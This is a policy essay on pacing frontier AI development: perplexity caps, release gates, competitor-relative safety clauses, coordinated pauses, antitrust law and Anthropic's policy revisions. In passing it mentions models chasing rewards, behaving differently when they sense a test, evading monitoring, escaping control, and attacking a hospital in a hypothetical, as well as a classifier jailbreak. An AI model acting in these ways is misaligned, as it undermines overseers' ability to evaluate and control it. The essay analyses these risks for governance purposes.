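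Comparing developers is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer's software treats a word as a single token, and its model gives that token a probability of 1/4. Another developer's software splits the word into two tokens, and its model gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models gave the whole word the same probability, but the first scores 1.39 per token and the second 0.69. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test data, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Other developers would still need shared test data, and OpenAI's comes from its internal codebase.

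### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit, mainly because it measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, along with a score for overall capability that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks.

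| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

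Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to game once it became a limit. A developer could, for instance, leave code out of the pretraining data, score badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program later. A limit on pretraining alone would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing its task. OpenAI had paused that kind of training after the Hugging Face break-in. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods and might then leap ahead as soon as the limit rose.

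A cap on pretraining might hold back better-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger pretrained models had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models are also becoming more aware of being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

His figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose that. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and lists the gains that perplexity misses. A limit that applied to any model with either a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145, for example, would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. Kaplan would add direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before using a new model to build the next. Computing power would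 not be a simple substitute for any of these. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, the level above which California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as a frontier model.

The OpenAI proposal has a larger gap than the choice of measure. Reuters noted that it does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A developer that reached such a limit would therefore not know what it had to do next.

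### What early stages can reveal

The best argument for stages is that they produce evidence while few people are exposed. Suppose a flaw in Tern's filter lets through one request in 100,000. Thirty testers making a total of 3,000 requests would have about a 3 percent chance of encountering it. Fifty security firms making a total of 200,000 requests would have about an 86 percent chance, and would encounter it twice on average. After general release, customers making 50 million requests would encounter it about 500 times.

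Real use also reveals behavior that tests miss. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how an evaluator would grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite, since a model that detects a test would be expected to behave better in it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often one would misbehave, which a limited release can measure.

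The partner stage supplies less evidence about deliberate misuse, because the developer has chosen partners who are unlikely to attempt it. Glasswing's partners had used a Mythos model since April, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted on Amazon's bypass of its classifiers. A month without serious misuse among fifty reputable security firms would similarly prove little about what criminals could do with Tern. The developer would need to pay some people to attack the filter during this stage.

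### Why later gates are harder to enforce

Each stage adds customers and revenue, so stopping costs more. Suppose the flaw in Tern's filter takes a month to repair, and nobody may use the model until then. In restricted use, the stoppage wastes $1 million of the testers' time. Once a thousand engineers rely on Tern, it also costs $5 million in lost productivity. Once the fifty security firms have access, the developer also loses $10 million in monthly fees and pays $4 million in compensation. After general release, it also loses $100 million in sales during the stoppage and $60 million from customers who never come back.

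Continuing also risks harm, but mostly to people other than the developer. In this example, the developer bears a quarter of the expected harm, through lawsuits and lost business.

| Stage when the flaw appears | Developer's cost of stopping | Expected harm from carrying on | Developer's share of the harm | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use | $1 million | $8 million | $2 million | Stop |
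| Wider internal use | $6 million | $30 million | $7.5 million | Stop |
| Vetted outside partners | $20 million | $64 million | $16 million | Carry on |
| General access | $180 million | $600 million | $150 million | Carry on |

At every stage, the expected harm exceeds the developer's cost of stopping, but the developer would choose to stop only at the first two. Changing its decision would take a penalty of just over $4 million at the partner stage and more than $30 million after general release. The table leaves out what customers lose when Tern is unavailable. After general release, those losses would have to exceed $420 million for continuing to be the better choice overall.

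The numbers are invented, but two decisions in 2026 fit the pattern. OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had any public customers. Anthropic, by the government's account, refused to withdraw Fable 5 after launch and did so only when ordered to. Anthropic also thought the jailbreak was minor, so revenue may not have been the deciding factor.

This favours putting the strictest gate early, and so do the risks inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened before any release gate could apply. Developers' internal models are also ahead of their public ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only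 when the data include unreleased models, so an overseer that waited for public releases would notice it late.

Few rules apply to this period. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework supplementing Anthropic's main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's 24-hour review and 14-day wait do apply to internal deployment, but the company can drop either one. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment before a developer starts training a new frontier model and another before its employees start using it. For Tern, the second assessment would come when stopping still cost $1 million.

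## Should a developer's obligations depend on what its competitors do?

A developer that stops early in testing loses less money than one that stops after release, but it still falls behind competitors that continue. Several developers have therefore tied some of their obligations to their competitors' conduct. Some of these clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, while others require it to do more, or to stop, when its competitors are careful too.

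### Clauses that lower a developer's duties

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with a published safety framework were explicitly or implicitly measuring their models' risk against what competitors already offered. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) collected the relevant clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit.

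The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is the most detailed. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Under such a clause, Tern's developer might be able to release Tern with its 80 percent filter if an equally capable competitor blocked only 70 percent of attack requests, but not if the competitor blocked 85 percent.

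Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is looser. The company writes that certain safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It may lower the level of security protecting a model's weights from theft if the model can do little more than public models with weaker security. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can already get. Google DeepMind also describes these security levels as recommendations, so it breaks no promise by lowering one.

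Meta's framework of February 2025 builds the comparison into its threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that once two companies have released equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because an attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

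Anthropic has changed its clause the most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them whenever a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. The February 2026 rewrite divided its safeguards into two sets. Anthropic plans to maintain the first whatever others do, including its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends the second, more ambitious set to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone.

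Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, also covers the case in which Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it. Anthropic's risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the report. These are real procedural checks, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it is comparing itself with.

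### What the comparison leaves out

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The idea is often sensible. A developer would waste effort guarding an explanation found in every chemistry textbook, because a model that repeats it adds almost no risk. Williams and colleagues accept this use and object only when the baseline is a competitor's model. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

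Suppose 1,000 people a year ask Tern for help with an attack, and a competitor offers an equally capable model with no filter. If everyone Tern refuses goes to the competitor, Tern's filter prevents nothing. But suppose only 70 percent go. If Tern's filter blocks 99 percent of these requests, Tern helps 10 people and refuses 990, of whom 693 get help from the competitor, for a total of 703. If the filter blocks 80 percent, Tern helps 200 and refuses 800, of whom 560 get help from the competitor, for a total of 760. The weaker filter lets 57 more people get help, compared with 190 more if there were no competitor. The competitor makes Tern's stronger filter much less valuable, but it is still worth having.

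The filter becomes worthless only if attackers know about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker may never have heard of the unguarded model, or may lack the hardware to run it, and two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone.

The argument hardly applies to other kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people it harms depends on how many people use it, and a competitor's bad advice does nothing to protect them. Nor does a competitor's risky model reduce the danger that a developer's own model will escape its control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent, and two escaped models could also help each other.

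Small increases also add up. Suppose Tern's developer and two competitors each receive a million attack requests a year, and each company's filter lets through 1 percent. Each company has a clause that allows it to relax its filter if doing so raises the number of attack requests that get through across the industry by no more than 10 percent, which the company does not consider a meaningful increase. If the companies relax their filters in turn, each can stay within its limit while the industry's total rises by more than 10 percent.

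| Company relaxing its filter | Additional requests let through | Industry total per year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 30,000 |
| Tern's developer | 3,000 | 33,000 |
| First competitor | 3,300 | 36,300 |
| Second competitor | 3,630 | 39,930 |

If each company does this once a quarter, the total after a year is about 94,000, more than three times the original 30,000. The average filter now blocks 96.9 percent of attack requests instead of 99. Yet every company can truthfully report that none of its changes raised the total by more than 10 percent, because each change was measured from a higher baseline than the one before. If the companies had to share a single 10 percent allowance, measured from the original total, the total could not have passed 33,000.

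Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster decline, in which one company drops its safeguards and the rest follow at once. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's would help, because companies with such a condition could not undercut one another. However, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the weakest company's.

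A developer may also misjudge its competitor. It can buy access to the competitor's public model, send it a few thousand attack requests and estimate how many the filter blocks. It is much harder to find out whether the competitor bans the accounts that sent them, or how well it protects its weights. Anthropic could not even tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Commercial pressure would make a developer more likely to underrate its competitor's safeguards than to overrate them, since it saves money by concluding that they are poor.

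Lowering a safeguard can also be legally risky. A company that installed a filter and later weakened it would struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the danger. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a miner who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the miner would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

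### The three scenarios in Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's policy also has clauses that raise its duties in response to competitors. Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
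| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

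A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Tern is good at breaking into networks but would probably not qualify, so neither duty to delay would apply to it. But METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the threshold may not be far off.

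The scenarios in Appendix A do not cover the case in which a race would be most dangerous. Suppose three competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only two of them are careful. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and the third competitor lacks strong safety measures, so neither of Anthropic's duties to delay applies. Anthropic left this gap deliberately, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

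A pause in the first scenario may also be short. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and no longer considers its lead significant once it shrinks to one month. If the competitor keeps working at the same speed, Anthropic's duty to delay ends after three months, whether or not it has contained the risk. This scenario could matter soon. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. But the scenario requires "clear evidence" about competitors' future models, and competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

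OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's Appendix A have opposite defaults when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic may continue unless it can establish that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. The appendix does not require Anthropic to pause in other cases, but the company remains free to do so and added a statement in April 2026 that it might.

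### Offers to pause if others do

In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause its work if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

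An expectation is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic risks little by making this offer if it thinks nobody will meet the conditions. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would never stop. Amodei's later statements also raise doubts about how much Anthropic wants the outcome. In November, he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants it to go more slowly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz would like him to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If Amodei would oppose even that pause, the June offer can cover only a slowdown.

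OpenAI had taken a different position the day before Anthropic's offer, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in in July brought the two companies' positions closer. Staff at both signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

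Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. An offer to pause once the others have paused does not solve the problem, because if every developer makes the same offer, none will pause first.

### Coordinated pausing

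*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test should stop first, and that its failure should oblige the other developers to stop too. The scheme has five steps, which Tern can illustrate.

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Tern breaks into fourteen simulated networks, four more than its threshold.
2. The developer of the failed model pauses specified work. Tern's developer stops the release and any training that would make Tern better at hacking.
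3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. Two competitors stop training their own models to hack.
4. Researchers analyse the ability, and developers put safeguards in place. They study how Tern got in and build better filters.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets a safety threshold, such as a filter that blocks 99 percent of attack requests.

The main advantage of making a developer's obligations depend on what its competitors do is that the developer could find a danger without falling behind them. That would ease the pressure Karnofsky described inside Anthropic, which would have had to stop alone after such a finding.

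The scheme could also tempt a developer to raise false alarms. A company that is a year behind loses little by pausing, so it might report a doubtful test result to halt the leader. An independent party would have to confirm the failure before competitors had to act on it. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes competitors pause.

| Version | Why competitors stop | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
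|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A competitor can ignore the pressure | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to stop | Companies have to check on one another | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they have agreed to stop if any model fails | The auditor needs access to every company | High, though less information passes between companies |
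| Law | A statute requires them to stop | A legislature has to pass it, and it may not reach foreign developers | Very low |

The last column gives a general assessment under US law. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but singled out antitrust law as an obstacle developers would have to overcome.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat certain agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Companies cannot defend these agreements by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The government brings criminal cases mainly over the automatically illegal kind, and convicted individuals, including executives,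 can go to prison for up to ten years.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. If three developers agreed not to release any model that failed the hacking test, a plaintiff would say they had limited the number of models on the market. The developers would reply that they had adopted a safety standard, and courts usually weigh the effects of industry standards. This defense would be weaker if they had agreed to stop training altogether or to release no more than two models a year.

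Even if a court agreed to weigh the effects, safety might not count for much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition harmed public safety. It reasoned that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, which only Congress could do. A developer that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. It would do better to argue that the pause helped competition, perhaps because customers will not buy AI they cannot trust.

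The US government has objected to joint delay before. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls, and they settled. A joint pause by AI developers would delay a hazard rather than a safeguard, but it would also be an agreement among competitors not to outdo one another.

A pause needs notification and penalties to work, but these also cause most of the legal trouble. If Tern's developer does not tell its competitors about the failed test, they have no reason to stop. If they can carry on without a penalty, one of them probably will. But a price-fixing cartel also needs to know what its members are doing and to punish those who cheat. A plaintiff could present the notices as exchanges of secret information about release dates, and the penalties as proof of an agreement. A looser scheme, in which each company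 reads about the failure in the news and makes its own decision, is much safer legally, but companies could ignore it much more easily.

A shared auditor would not remove the problem. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books, partly through separate contracts with each of them. Developers could face a similar claim if each hired the same auditor knowing that the others had accepted the same duty to stop. The auditor could reduce this risk by keeping each company's plans confidential and reporting only whether a model had passed.

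### Routes around antitrust law

A statute is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. They may also lobby for the law together, as the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

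Developers have also asked for permission to coordinate voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of their work, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

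Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies wondered whether the request for an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed it as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The American Conservative argued that pacing would produce a cartel that shut out newcomers.

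These critics have identified a real danger. The leading companies would benefit from a rule that froze everyone's position, and joint discussions about release dates could easily turn into discussions about prices or customers. Congress could reduce the danger with a narrow waiver that covered only safety tests and the pauses that follow them, required a government official to attend the discussions, and expired after a year or two. It could also leave developers well behind the frontier free to catch up. These limits would make the waiver less useful to a cartel, but they might also make it less attractive to the companies.

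Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over the waiver suggests. One possible route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to weigh the effects of qualifying joint research ventures. If the companies notify the government, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple. Developers could probably use it to build a better attack filter together, but an agreement to stop training does not look much like joint research. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial.

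Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would make a criminal case very unlikely, but it would not stop a customer, a competitor or a state attorney general from suing. The Defense Production Act offers broader protection for voluntary agreements made for national defence, but the government would have to initiate and supervise them.

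Courts could also impose a pause. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the dangers. If a judge ordered all five to stop, the antitrust problem would largely disappear because they would be obeying the court. A settlement would be riskier, since the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that the terms of a settlement between competitors can violate antitrust law. A court order would still leave companies outside the lawsuit free to continue.

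### When a competitor's conduct should matter

The best argument for making a developer's duties depend on its competitors is that a careful developer can lose its influence by stopping alone. A competitor takes its customers and perhaps its researchers, and the most advanced models then come from a company that cares less about safety. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

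This argument is strong for a year-long pause but weak for one of a few weeks. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months and delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for competitors to do the same. It has also held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic went public during the same period in the largest offering on record. A developer in that position can take on some duties that don't depend on what its competitors do.

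Whether a developer's obligations should depend on its competitors also depends on the kind of harm. A competitor's unguarded model makes Tern's attack filter less useful, so there is at least a case for taking that model into account. But it does not reduce the harm if Tern's own agents break out of a test and attack a hospital. Duties to contain a model, monitor it and report incidents protect people whatever competitors do, so developers should not be able to lower them because a competitor is careless. A duty to stop training for a long time is the best candidate for being conditional on what competitors do, because a developer has the most to lose by taking that step alone.

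The most serious objection to such a condition is that the developer who benefits from it usually decides whether it has been met. This is fairly easy to fix for a clause that lowers a developer's obligations. Tern's developer could ask an independent evaluator to send the same 2,000 attack requests to both companies' public models, and could lower its target only after the evaluator had published the results. The permission could lapse after 90 days unless a new test confirmed it, so the target would rise again if the competitor had improved its filter.

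It is much harder to show that a competitor has stopped training. Anthropic points out that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a government can conceal a missile silo, and that the chips used for training have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades.

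Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making a slowdown verifiable, and since November METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could tell each company that the other had stopped training. But its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, so METR could confirm that this run had ended without knowing whether another had begun. It would need records of all the large computing centres that each company owns or rents, and permission to share its conclusion with a competitor. Other developers would also have to trust METR, which The American Conservative claims has funding and family ties to Anthropic's leadership. A competitor asked to stop on the basis of METR's findings might raise the same objection. American companies might accept a government inspector more readily.

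American inspectors would have no access to Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, described Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race cannot slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, it could pause alone for less time than its lead, but a longer pause would need China's cooperation. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which either country could use to tell the other about a failed test. The governments would still need inspectors or some way to monitor each other's large computing centres to confirm that developers had then stopped training.

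## Who may rewrite a commitment, and what does the law require when they do?

Confirming that a developer has stopped training would be of little use if the developer could rewrite its duty to stop. Suppose that on March 10, five days before release, Tern's developer wants to lower its filter target from 99 percent to 80. If it can change the rule alone, it can lower the target without telling anyone. If it has to give notice, it must disclose the new target and perhaps explain it, but critics and officials have time to object only if the notice comes before the change. If the change needs consent, an overseer can refuse or ask for something in return, such as identity checks on customers. If a court has approved the commitment, the developer has to persuade a judge that circumstances justify the lower target.

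Most AI commitments leave the decision to the developer and differ only in the notice it owes.

| Instrument | Who decides on a change | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a change log |
| A framework under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The new text and a justification within 30 days |
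| A framework under the EU's Code of Practice | The developer, above a minimum it cannot rewrite | The full text, sent to EU officials within five business days |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms with Delaware and California | OpenAI for its own governance; the states must agree to release it from its undertakings | Advance notice to the attorney general of major governance changes |
| A court-approved decree | A judge | A chance to object in court |

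### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years. In version 1.0, Anthropic's main promise, printed in bold on the second page, was to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. Anthropic added in a footnote that another company's dangerous language model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable.

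Under the same document, each update to the policy needed approval from the board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. The document mentioned substantially loosening the policy only as a response to an extreme emergency.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented version 2.0 as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.0 appeared stricter in one respect, because Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

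But version 2.0 also widened the clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were less careful. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic said that if it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic also replaced tests fixed in advance with assessments that its staff would design as they went. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that "practically nothing is predefined" any more, and that the evidence would go to a chief executive with strong reasons to release the model.

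| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promises to pause; foresees substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Keeps the promise; drops fixed tests; widens the escape clause; requires full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
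| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Removes the promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
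| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the research threshold again; narrows the group of staff who see fully unredacted reports |

Anthropic made some of the smaller changes just before a rule would apply or just after it had trouble complying. When it lengthened the testing interval in version 2.0, it also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main chemical and biological danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an insider. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was still deciding which attackers the standard had to keep out days before it had to meet that standard itself.

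### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 3.0 no longer contains the promise to pause or lists the safeguards that Anthropic would need at more distant levels of ability. It also makes protection against theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They add that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

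Anthropic's earlier rules required it to develop an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The case had to explain the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own and what the company had done about it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming difficult and called for more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a more distant one. Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not avoid the analysis for that model, but the policy would no longer require one the next time.

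Anthropic replaced the old promises with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Someone outside the company must review a report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge its conclusions. This version also added the competitor clauses in Appendix A.

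Anthropic's roadmap is a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this on October 6, almost three months early. A goal with a date and a test is easier to check than a promise to define a future safety level. But Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and can change them. It says only that it will strive not to make a goal easier just because the company cannot reach it.

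The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning. The Trust has some indirect power because it helps choose the board, but it cannot veto a revision. Since version 3.2, it has been able to veto Anthropic's choice of an outside reviewer for a Risk Report, so it has more formal control over that choice than over the policy itself.

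### The threshold Anthropic has since met

The rewrite had practical consequences within nine months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that Anthropic had amended its stock market prospectus on November 10 to say that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

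This route to the threshold requires AI progress to double in speed and the trend to seem likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

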